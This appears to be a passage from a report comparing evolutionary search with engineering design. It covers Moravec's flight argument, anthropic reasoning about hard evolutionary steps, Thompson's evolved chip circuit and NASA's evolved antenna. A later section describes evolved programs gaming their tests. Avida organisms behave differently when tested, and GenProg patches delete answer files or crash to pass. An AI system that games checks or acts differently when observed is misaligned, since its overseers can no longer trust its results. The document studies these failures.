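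Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* considers the objection that birds took billions of generations to evolve, so engineers might have to evolve flying machines through generations of crashes. It concludes from historical data that someone who had forecast powered flight from the date when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle would have been right.

It is less clear whether engineers also matched the quality of evolution's designs. AI Impacts (2020), a project that studies the future of AI, compared two animals with a range of aircraft on two measures of energy efficiency. The first is distance per unit of energy, and the second multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, so that heavy flyers get credit for their weight. The table gives the middle estimates for some of these flyers.

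| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Gossamer Albatross, powered by its pilot's muscles | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone | 112 | 1,490 |

An early announcement of the results, *Flights of wonder*, said that "Evolution mostly won." In 2022, AI Impacts added the Zephyr, which scores about fifty times higher than the albatross when the measure includes mass. AI Impacts now concludes that engineers win on that measure.

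The Zephyr's score is misleading, though, because it leaves out the sunlight that the drone collects in flight. Taken literally, 112 kg·m/J means the drone can fly 1,100 metres on the energy needed to lift it by one metre. The best gliders travel only about 70 metres for each metre of height they lose, so most of the Zephyr's energy must have come from the Sun. AI Impacts also left out the wind energy that the animals use, but the albatross's score corresponds to a believable 22 metres. Excluding the Zephyr, the albatross is 3.6 times as efficient as the best remaining aircraft. The butterfly's huge lead in distance per energy is due in large part to its weight of about half a gram, and AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* calls the underlying figures "very rough estimates".

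AI Impacts treats its efficiency comparisons between animals and machines as weak evidence about what evolution or engineering could achieve, because the sample is small and neither the animals nor the machines were built purely for efficiency. But Moravec's argument doesn't require engineers to match evolution's efficiency. The Wright Flyer flew even though it was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross, and an artificial mind could likewise work while using far more energy than a brain.

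The choice of flight as the example is a bigger weakness. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), a plan for a wider study, lists flight as one of about thirty problems. Another is the work of the liver, which no machine can yet take over permanently. Someone who reasoned from the liver instead of flight would be much less confident than Moravec.

### Why every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded

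Flight also differs from intelligence in that people could still be here to notice if no animal had ever flown. Shulman makes this point with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet, so bats are evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because without intelligence nobody would be here to observe its absence.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possible worlds. In one, a smooth series of improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and such brains evolve on most planets with life. In the other, their evolution takes such extraordinary luck that it happens on only one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup>. In both worlds, every civilisation that looks into its past finds that evolution produced it. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only worlds that produced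 observers can be observed from within.

The effect matters for estimates of how much computation a search needs, because the total includes the candidates that failed. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, rerunning evolution would require simulating about a million planets on average, so 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP per planet becomes 10<sup>47</sup> in total. At one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, the total is too large to have any practical meaning.

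### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what the existence of observers is evidence for. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a fair coin. God creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. Suppose you know this and find yourself in room 7. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

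Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in a group called the reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A random person has a 1 in 10 chance of being in room 7 if the coin lands heads and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it lands tails. Once you learn that you are in room 7, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

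Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so it starts out 100 times as likely as heads. But your room number is 100 times as likely under heads, so you end up at even odds.

Shulman's example of a radio show makes SIA intuitive. The host flips a coin, then phones one random number if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should suspect tails. Under SIA, existing is evidence in the same way as getting a call. Critics can reply that the analogy fails because the people who weren't called are real and could have answered, but there was no similar group of people waiting to exist.

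The two assumptions give very different results for the evolution of intelligence. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved civilisations, all of them see that evolution succeeded, whether success is common or extremely rare, so the fact that humans evolved doesn't change the odds. Under SIA, that fact multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve by 10<sup>1000</sup>, because a world where it is easy has that many times more planets with observers like us. Even someone who had thought it a trillion trillion times more probable that intelligence is hard to evolve would become practically certain that this was false.

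SIA still allows for some difficulty in evolving intelligence. It counts only observers who share our evidence, which is that our civilisation took 4.5 billion years to appear and that we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, fewer observers might have that evidence.

SIA would save the evolutionary argument, but it has a serious drawback. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between the two assumptions. A reader who wants the answer to depend on biology has to use SSA and look for facts that the selection effect did not guarantee.

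### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees that each step in our own ancestry happened at least once, but not that clever animals evolved on other branches. If one theory implies that octopus-like intelligence appears on only 1% of planets with civilisations, and a rival theory implies that it appears on all of them, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 100.

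The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, along with memory and tool use. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and one captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Moravec discussed octopuses and squid in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, when only a few controlled experiments had tested how fast they learn.

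These cases are evidence against a huge barrier between the first nervous systems and clever animals, but they don't rule one out. An octopus brain may work on principles that don't scale up, just as a chess program can beat any human and still be useless as a starting point for general intelligence. The wormlike ancestor may also have had some rare feature that made all these brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once. Crows, elephants and humans all got their large brains after an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs, so one lucky impact may have helped all three.

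No other living species has advanced from intelligence like a crow's to intelligence like a human's. But humans occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and drove competitors extinct, which weakens the evidence that this step is difficult. The first species to reach human-level intelligence may usually prevent a second from doing so.

### The timing of the major steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, on average, than a planet stays habitable, which would make Earth a rare exception. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which Shulman and Bostrom expect to support life for about 5.5 billion years. Nothing in biology suggests that the typical time should be close to a planet's lifetime, and if it were far shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier. However, these dates only rule out the short times.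 Carter preferred "far longer" to "about the same" because he assumed from the start that typical times could lie almost anywhere.

The economist Robin Hanson used the same dates to put an upper limit on the number of unlikely steps. He imagined people who each have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. Suppose one lock would normally take a hundred hours and another a million years. The people who succeed still spend about the same time on each, on average. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the times about how hard the hard locks are, but we can learn something about how many locks there are. If there are many, successful people nearly always open the last one just before the hour ends.

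In evolution, a *hard step* is one whose expected time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. On planets where all *n* hard steps happen in time, their dates are spread roughly like *n* points dropped at random on the timeline. The chance that all of them fall within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is then

probability = *f*<sup> *n*</sup>

Earth has about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so *f* is 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With seven, 21% would, and with twenty, about 1% would. Shulman puts the likely number of hard steps between zero and seven.

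Few of these steps can be recent. If there were seven, and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the other six also happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Under the same model, simulating one planet for longer can take far less computation than simulating many planets. While success is still unlikely, its probability grows as the *n*th power of the time available, where *n* is the number of hard steps. Suppose that there are five hard steps and that one planet in 10<sup>20</sup> succeeds. Simulating one planet for 10,000 times as long would multiply its chance of success by 10,000<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, so the computation would grow by a factor of about 10,000 instead of 10<sup>20</sup>. With five steps and odds of one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, the run would still have to be 10<sup>200</sup>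 times longer. The dates cannot exclude such odds, because even a few steps can each be arbitrarily hard. The model also leaves out dead ends. If most planets quickly evolve a nervous system that can't be extended and that crowds out better ones, the timing of the steps on successful planets would not reveal it.

### Where the difficulty could still be

The location of any hard steps matters a great deal to an engineer. The origin of life may have been a fluke, but AI developers don't have to repeat it. Shulman sees three possibilities for what came after the first nervous systems. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from there. There may be one hard step between clever animals and people. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

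The evidence from animals and dates best supports the argument from problem difficulty for the stretch of evolution from simple nervous systems to clever animals. It doesn't show which of Shulman's three possibilities is correct or when human-level AI will arrive. If the hard steps all came early, Shulman expects that human-level AI may follow AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee with little warning.

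Evolution's luck also matters less to an engineer who can study the brain it produced. Chalmers has a separate argument for AI, based on copying the brain's workings in a computer. That argument doesn't depend on how rarely intelligence evolves, because a brain that evolves on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> would be no harder to scan than one that evolves on every planet.

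## An evolved circuit and an evolved antenna compared with engineers' designs

No engineer has built a rival to the human brain, but two small pieces of evolved hardware allow a closer comparison between search and design. One is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved on a chip in the mid-1990s. The other is a radio antenna that NASA launched on three spacecraft in 2006. A contractor had earlier designed an antenna for the same job by conventional methods.

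### A circuit with no clock

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Thompson set out to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Such a circuit could decode data sent down a telephone line, but he meant the task only as a first step towards pattern recognition.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry a computer can rearrange by loading new settings into its memory. His had a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours, but he used only a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell took 18 bits of settings, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. There are about 10<sup>542</sup> such strings, and the program could load any of them without damaging the chip.

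An engineer with a clock could easily tell the two tones apart by counting ticks. If the clock ticks a million times a second, half a cycle of the 10 kHz tone lasts 50 ticks and half a cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts 500. Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought such fast parts could not measure such a slow signal unaided.

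The search began with 50 random strings. To score one, the computer loaded it onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, five of each kind, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The order of the bursts was random and changed every time. A circuit therefore couldn't score well by alternating its answers, as the networks in the food-and-poison experiment did. The score was

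fitness = 1/10 × | *k*<sub>1</sub> × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*<sub>2</sub> × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could use a high output for either tone. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of parents chosen by rank. They were often spliced from two parents and had an average of 2.7 random mutations each.

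Finding a usable score took several attempts. An earlier version checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1. Like the silent lock, it gave no credit for partial progress, and those experiments failed. The measuring equipment also gave slightly different readings for the two tones even when a circuit passed its input through unchanged. The constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, which differ by only 0.7%, cancel that effect. Without them, the search got stuck on these useless circuits.

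Each evaluation took five seconds, so a generation took a little over four minutes. The table shows how the best circuit changed, with times calculated at that rate.

| Generation | Testing time | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Constant 5 volts for both tones |
| 220 | 15 hours | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | 1.9 days | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
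| 1,400 | 4.1 days | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | 8.1 days | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches during the 10 kHz tone |
| 3,500 | 10.1 days | Correct except for infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | 11.9 days | No visible errors |

Thompson let the run continue and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as his result, although he saw no improvement in the last thousand generations. The run's 250,000 evaluations amount to 14.5 days of testing. He says the whole experiment took two to three weeks and none of his own time, since he was busy with another project. He must mean only the run, because he also had to build the test electronics and get the score right.

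### Cells that mattered without a connection

The circuit did not work like a digital circuit, and Thompson wrote that the waveforms of generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer." The chip's designers intended each cell's output to be fully on or fully off, but the cell's transistors can also produce voltages in between. The score depended only on the average output, so selection kept any electrical behaviour that raised the score.

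To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Some cells had such a small effect that he had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes to detect it. In the end, 32 cells could not be fixed without making the circuit worse, and some of these had no path to the output through any wire or cell. The worst disruption came from fixing a cell whose own result went nowhere. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

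Later tests explained part of this. The unconnected cells lie next to, or on, the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and they slightly change the delays. It is less clear how the circuit measures time. Every loop in it comes to rest within tens of nanoseconds of the start of a pulse and stays at rest until the pulse ends. Within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output shows whether the pulse was long or short. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. One guess is that a charge slowly builds up or leaks away somewhere in the silicon during the pulse.

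Some evolved circuits are easier to understand. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes an earlier circuit that Thompson evolved on simulated gates with delays of about a nanosecond. It had to oscillate at about 4 kHz, which is also far slower than its parts. Analysis showed that it ran two fast oscillations at nearly the same frequency and used the slow beat between them. The simulation contained only the physics its programmers had put in, so they could work out how the circuit produced its output.

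Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his tone circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, but he admitted that a "genius" might prove him wrong. Nobody built a competing circuit under the same restrictions. An engineer could, for example, make a clock from the permitted parts by joining a few cells into a ring that oscillates by itself, then count its cycles. Nobody knows how many cells that design would need, so the evolved circuit's small size is impressive but does not establish that it is smaller than what an engineer could design.

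### Why the circuit depended on its surroundings

At about 31 °C, the temperature at which the circuit evolved, its output was steady at 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and at 0 for any tone below 1.6 kHz, although selection had tested only two frequencies. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures the output was still mostly correct, but it briefly switched to the wrong value during one of the tones.

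A large drift in the circuit's frequency limits caused those small errors. When the chip was about 8 degrees cooler, the lower limit fell from 1.6 kHz to below 1.04 kHz, the frequency of the slower test tone. When it was about 12 degrees warmer, the upper limit rose from 4.5 kHz to above 10.4 kHz. By comparison, the delay of an ordinary logic gate typically changes by well under 1% per degree.

The circuit's sensitivity to temperature comes partly from the task. With no clock, any circuit on this chip would have to take its timing from resistance, capacitance and delays, all of which vary with temperature. The rest comes from selection. During the run, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that whole range. A string that would also have worked at 43 °C scored no higher than one that wouldn't, so selection did not favor it.

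Position on the chip had a similar effect. Thompson loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region, whose cells were nominally identical but had slightly different delays and capacitances. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the population had fully recovered. At five seconds per evaluation, that took about seven hours, or 2% of the original search. When he moved the new population back, the best circuit again got worse, but a different one worked perfectly. Performance also fell on a different chip of the same type.

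The circuit did exactly what Thompson wanted, but it had overfitted to one piece of silicon, and moving it served as a held-out test.

Engineers avoid the problem by giving up much of what the silicon can do. As Thompson describes it, they divide a system into parts they can understand, restrict how those parts affect each other, and repeat this at larger scales. Otherwise they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. A digital designer also makes each cell wait for its inputs to settle, usually with a clock. Following these rules uses extra cells and time, but the resulting design depends only on whether signals are on or off, so it will work on any chip that meets the manufacturer's specification.

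### Selecting across several chips and temperatures

The obvious remedy is to vary the conditions during the search. Thompson planned to score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures by electric heat pumps and run at different supply voltages. A candidate would have to do well on all of them.

Running the ten chips side by side would keep the running time the same, as Thompson expected, but the equipment would cost roughly ten times as much. Testing ten conditions one after another on a single chip would have taken 145 days instead of 14.5. Ten chips also can't cover every combination of conditions. Three temperatures and three voltages on each of ten chips already make 90 combinations, and Thompson accepted that success was not certain. The search may also need more generations. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson,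 Harvey and Husbands (1995) identified the number of trials as the main burden of evolving hardware and warned that requiring robustness can increase it.

They succeeded once, with a much smaller system. Their evolved controller used 32 bits of memory and a few other components to keep a real robot away from walls, and it still worked if any one bit got stuck. Each bit can stick at 0 or 1, so there are only 64 such faults, though there are 1,984 possible pairs of them. Layzell judged that testing every possible fault would be impractical for larger systems. One alternative was to evolve a second population, of faults, that would concentrate on the circuits' weak spots.

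*On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) took up the plan to vary the physical conditions, and *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) continued the work. Meanwhile, the manufacturer, Xilinx, discontinued the chip family that much of this research depended on.

Other engineers have proposed letting a circuit evolve again whenever conditions change. Tech Briefs describes this approach for space missions, where electronics may face temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C. Thompson's population recovered quickly on its new patch of silicon, which suggests that the approach could work. However, the processor that runs the search has to survive the same conditions, as Kumar noted in an abstract from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Researchers there tested some of the parts such a processor would need,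 but only from −180 to 120 °C.

### NASA's evolved antenna

The Space Technology 5 mission sent three small satellites to take measurements in the Earth's magnetic environment. Their antennas had to cover a wide range of directions and frequencies with a circularly polarised wave, one whose electric field rotates as it travels. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, identified this combination as the hardest part of the specification.

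The team ran two evolutionary algorithms that described a bent wire in different ways. The first used a list of numbers, and the second used a tree of building instructions (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011, *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*). An instruction could add a length of wire or change the direction of the next piece. Only the tree allowed a wire to branch. Both algorithms evolved one arm and repeated it four times around the centre.

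A simulator then calculated the currents in each wire and the radio waves they would produce. The fitness function multiplied three measures, one of which was how much of the signal would bounce back towards the transmitter instead of leaving the antenna. Because wires can't be bent exactly as drawn, the program also simulated copies with small random errors and gave the design the score of its worst copy.

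Thompson planned the same remedy for his chips, but it is far easier to apply in a simulator. Testing an altered wire takes only a few random numbers and another run of the program, whereas testing an altered chip requires another physical chip. The remedy protects only against the kinds of error the programmers thought of, not against a flaw in the simulator itself, so the team built the best antenna from each algorithm and measured it.

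The contractor's antenna was a quadrifilar helix, in which four wires wind around a common axis. It needed an extra circuit to feed the wires at slightly different times, which the evolved antennas did not need. The team's papers differ on how the designs compared. Lohn, Hornby and Linden called the evolved designs comparable to the contractor's in *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (2008), but Hornby and colleagues wrote three years later that both evolved designs had outperformed it. The evolved antennas were much more efficient. Each satellite carried two antennas, and in the team's tests on a mock-up of the spacecraft, two of the contractor's antennas radiated 38% of the power supplied to them, one of each kind radiated 80%, and two evolved antennas radiated 93%.

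The labour figures are closer. The team estimated that the work up to the first prototype took about three person-months for the evolved antenna and five for the contractor's. These estimates cover a single project and come from the developers of the evolutionary method, but they are still stronger evidence than most such claims because two groups worked on the same specification at the same time.

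The computing was a small part of the job. According to a NASA statement published by SpaceNews, a network of computers took about 10 hours to complete the first design. Such searches can go through millions of candidates. To get through one million in 10 hours, a single machine would have 36 milliseconds for each candidate, while a hundred machines sharing the work could spend 3.6 seconds on each.

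### A new orbit and a new search

NASA then changed the orbit. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the requirements changed during flight-qualification testing, after the team had built its two best antennas. The satellites would now fly much lower, so the antenna also had to work in directions close to straight up. The first designs were weak there because the signals from their four identical arms largely cancelled out.

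The team changed the fitness function to reward coverage in the new directions. They also dropped the four-way symmetry and evolved a single arm, because they recognised from their knowledge of antennas that no symmetrical design would remove the gap overhead. With these changes, Hornby and colleagues evolved a new set of designs in less than a month. NASA built, tested and approved one of them, and it became the first evolved hardware in space when the satellites launched on 22 March 2006. The mission also flew the conventional type of antenna, so NASA did not have to rely on the evolved one alone.

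The redesign is perhaps the best evidence for search in this case. An engineer who has tuned a shape by hand may have to repeat much of the work when the requirements change, whereas the team could reuse its simulator and nearly all of its program. The size of the advantage is unknown because there is no figure for how long the contractor would have needed to revise the helix.

### Why search could compete

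Both searches could score a candidate design in seconds, and the scores closely matched how the design really performed. Thompson got accurate scores by testing circuits on the real chip. Layzell explains that commercial circuit simulators are built on the assumption that components will be used in conventional ways, so an unconventional circuit evolved in one is unlikely to work when somebody builds it. NASA could use a simulator because well-known equations describe a bent piece of wire, even one with a bizarre shape. Neither method is as easy for a robot that has to see its surroundings, because a realistic simulation may take as long as a real trial.

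The specifications were also short. Two tones and an output voltage define Thompson's task completely, and a few frequencies, directions and dimensions define most of NASA's. Nobody could write down everything an aircraft's control system must do in every situation and then test each candidate on all of it. Layzell, who was enthusiastic about evolved hardware, wrote in 1998 that the field was nowhere near producing such a system.

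Even under these favourable conditions, search cut the labour on the first antenna by only about 40%. The remaining three person-months amount to roughly 500 hours of work, mostly spent setting up the problem, building prototypes and measuring them. The computing took 10 hours, so a much faster search would hardly have reduced the total. The labour figure leaves out the decades of physics and programming behind the simulator, but the contractor's engineers drew on the same physics when they designed the helix.

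## Digital organisms and programs that exploited their tests

Many searches lack the short specifications and accurate scores that Thompson and NASA had. Lehman and colleagues collected stories of what happened in some of these searches through the mailing lists of researchers who evolve programs, robots and artificial organisms. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which cover the work of more than 50 people. The researchers told their own stories and became co-authors.

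The collection includes searches that exploited their tests in unrelated projects over more than twenty years, with different software and goals, so one programmer's carelessness can't explain the behaviour. The collection can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the searches in which nothing odd occurred, and the organisers picked the best stories. Lehman and colleagues still conclude that surprises are common. They may be right, since papers usually describe only the final, successful version of an experiment, but their conclusion rests more on their experience of the field than on the 32 cases. They suggest a survey to measure the frequency.

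### Ofria's filter for faster organisms

One of the anecdotes comes from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, who works with a system called Avida. Its "digital organisms" are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Avida supplies them with numbers and speeds up any organism that performs certain calculations on those numbers, so that organism replicates sooner.

Ofria was studying evolution at high mutation rates, where, according to Caltech, a slow replicator can outcompete a faster one if mutations harm it less. He wanted to study this robustness by itself, so he had to stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster.

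Ofria therefore added a filter. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. He expected this to stop replication rates from improving.

The rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed the filter. In the population, where the numbers were different, they replicated faster than their ancestors. In an earlier account in Discover (2005), the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. Either behaviour would pass, because the filter deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents.

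The organisms didn't need to be aware of the test to evade it, though Ofria joked to Discover that they had decided to "play dead". Suppose one mutation makes an organism perform a rewarded calculation on all numbers, and a much rarer one makes it do so on all numbers except those in the test. The filter deletes the first mutant every time, but the second passes and multiplies, so the only gains in speed that survive are those the filter can't detect.

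Ofria then gave the test environment random numbers, drawn the same way as those given to the population. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. Some organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only part of the time, at random.

Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time, which gives it a 50% chance of passing the filter. Some invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose that ordinary organisms just maintain their numbers from one round to the next, and that performing the task doubles an organism's offspring in that round. An organism that performs it with probability *p* passes the filter with probability 1 − *p*, and then multiplies by an average of 1 + *p* per round. Exact copies don't face the filter again, because only a mutation triggers it. After *t* rounds, one such mutant has on average

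descendants = (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>

With *p* = 0.5, the average is 0.5 just after the filter, 0.75 after one round and 1.125 after two, so the mutant's line is ahead of an ordinary one by the second round. The table shows the results after ten rounds.

| How often the organism performs the task | Chance of passing the filter | Average descendants after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 1 |
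| 25% of the time | 75% | 7 |
| 50% | 50% | 29 |
| 75% | 25% | 67 |
| 90% | 10% | 61 |
| Always | 0% | 0 |

Frequent mutations reduce the advantage, because every mutated descendant has to pass the filter again. If one copy in five has a new mutation, the population of the 50% organism still grows by a factor of about 1.35 per round. If every copy has one, the population shrinks to 0.75 of its size each round and dies out.

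Ofria's third version of the filter worked. Instead of testing each mutant once, it continuously tracked replication rates along each lineage and immediately deleted any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer survive by behaving differently in a separate test or by getting one lucky result.

### A wrong measure, an incomplete test and an unintended pattern

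Ordinary fitness functions have gaps similar to those in Ofria's deletion filter. In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. To get them to move over land, he scored each by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted to travel further.

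Speed over ten seconds was the wrong measure because it included motion that came from the creature's starting height. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. This small change added some simulation to every evaluation and meant running the search again. A run of 300 creatures for 100 generations took about three hours on a computer with 32 processors.

Fixing a flawed test once isn't always enough. Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each was a long, top-heavy pole that fell head first and swung its foot into the air without jumping.

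GenProg could return an empty list instead of sorting because its tests didn't check that the output still contained the original numbers. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes a similar result from GenProg's early days. Attackers could take over a web server through the feature that receives data from visitors. Given five tests of the server's normal functions, GenProg removed the whole feature. After the researchers added a sixth test, it produced a good repair.

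Other programs evolved by GenProg exploited the way the tests ran:

| What the test checked | What passed |
|---|---|
| Whether the output matched a file of correct answers | A program that deleted the file and output nothing |
| Whether the program used too much processor time | A program that slept forever |
| Whether the test software for the language PHP reported a failure | A program that always crashed, because GenProg misread the error code |

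Deleting the file also gave the other candidates perfect scores, so many apparently perfect programs appeared at once. The researchers had to inspect them by hand to find out why.

Program repair also provides better evidence than the anecdotes of how often a search goes wrong. Researchers in the field call a patch *plausible* if the repaired program passes all the tests, and *correct* if it fixes the bug and does nothing else. Qi and colleagues examined the plausible patches from GenProg and two other tools and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect, as *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) recounts. This result covers only patches that had passed weak test suites, so it doesn't show how often other searches, such as one for a walking robot, will go wrong.

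The scoring rule was adequate in the experiment where networks exploited the alternating order of food and poison. The researchers had randomised which foods were poisonous in each generation, so that evolution couldn't build the answers in, but they had overlooked the order in which the foods appeared. In the published version, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), each network encountered four foods a day in random order, two of them poisonous. A network that simply alternated between eating and not eating would be right only half the time. Shuffling a list takes almost no programming, but to find the problem the researchers had to analyse the networks and see how they scored so well with hardly any connections.

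### Why a search often finds the loophole first

Selection keeps whatever scores well, whether or not it does what the designer wanted. The search tends to find the high-scoring solution that random changes can reach most easily, which is often a loophole.

Evolutionary search can reach falling over more easily than walking. When a uniform tower of height *h* metres topples, its centre moves sideways by *h*/2, which gives an average speed of *h*/20 metres per second over ten seconds. A two-metre tower scores 0.1 and a ten-metre tower scores 0.5. Every increase in height raises the score a little, so the search can proceed in small steps. Walking requires joints, muscles and timing that work together, and a mutation that provides only one of them may add nothing to the score. GenProg's empty list was also easy to reach, because a program can return one without doing any sorting.

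Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici found evidence of this effect in real robots with two wheels and two light sensors. A well-known design steers such a robot towards a light by connecting each sensor to the opposite wheel. Many of the evolved robots instead reached the light by spinning in loops. The researchers analysed the possible settings and found that a very large share produced spinning, while only a tiny share had the delicate balance that the classic design required.

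The spinning robots, however, reached the light as required without exploiting a fault in the test. Their solution was the easiest to find, and it was also better than the textbook one because it kept working at higher speeds, got stuck in corners less often and was less sensitive to differences between individual robots. A surprising result therefore does not by itself show that the test was wrong.

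### Surprises that the experimenters welcomed

Lehman and colleagues describe other cases in which evolution exceeded the experimenters' expectations. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a program for choosing which of several input signals to forward, and the program seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected a bug, so they tested it on every possible input. The program was right every time because it used the order in which the system applied its rules. This check was conclusive, but it was possible only because there were few possible inputs. A sorting program can't be checked this way because there are too many lists to test.

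Another team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so it could keep walking after damage. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot could not walk if its feet never touched the ground. The search found a gait for that case, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Like Sims's falling creatures, it met the stated conditions in a way nobody had considered. The team welcomed it because they wanted as many different gaits as possible.

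A third case is less clear. Digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients, and they lost points for stepping off it. They couldn't sense where it ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to go one step too far. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end. Lehman and colleagues call this solution elegant. But if the trail was always the same length, the organism relied on an accidental feature of the test, as the food-and-poison networks did, and a longer trail would have revealed this.

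The strongest case for evolutionary search also comes from Avida. Ofria and his colleagues wanted organisms to evolve an operation called *equals*, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit. The shortest program Ofria could write for it had 19 lines. Discover puts the chance of producing it by random mutation alone at about one in 10<sup>27</sup>. The operation evolved in 23 of 50 runs, each lasting 16,000 generations. The evolved versions used 17 to 43 instructions, so the shortest may have been slightly shorter than Ofria's, if both counts cover the same code.

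This success depended on the researchers also rewarding simpler operations with extra speed. When they removed those rewards, *equals* never evolved. Ofria later limited the supply of numbers for each operation, which allowed several types of organism to coexist. All the runs then succeeded, in about a fifth of the time. This change sped up the search far more than a faster computer of the period could have.

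### What the repairs cost

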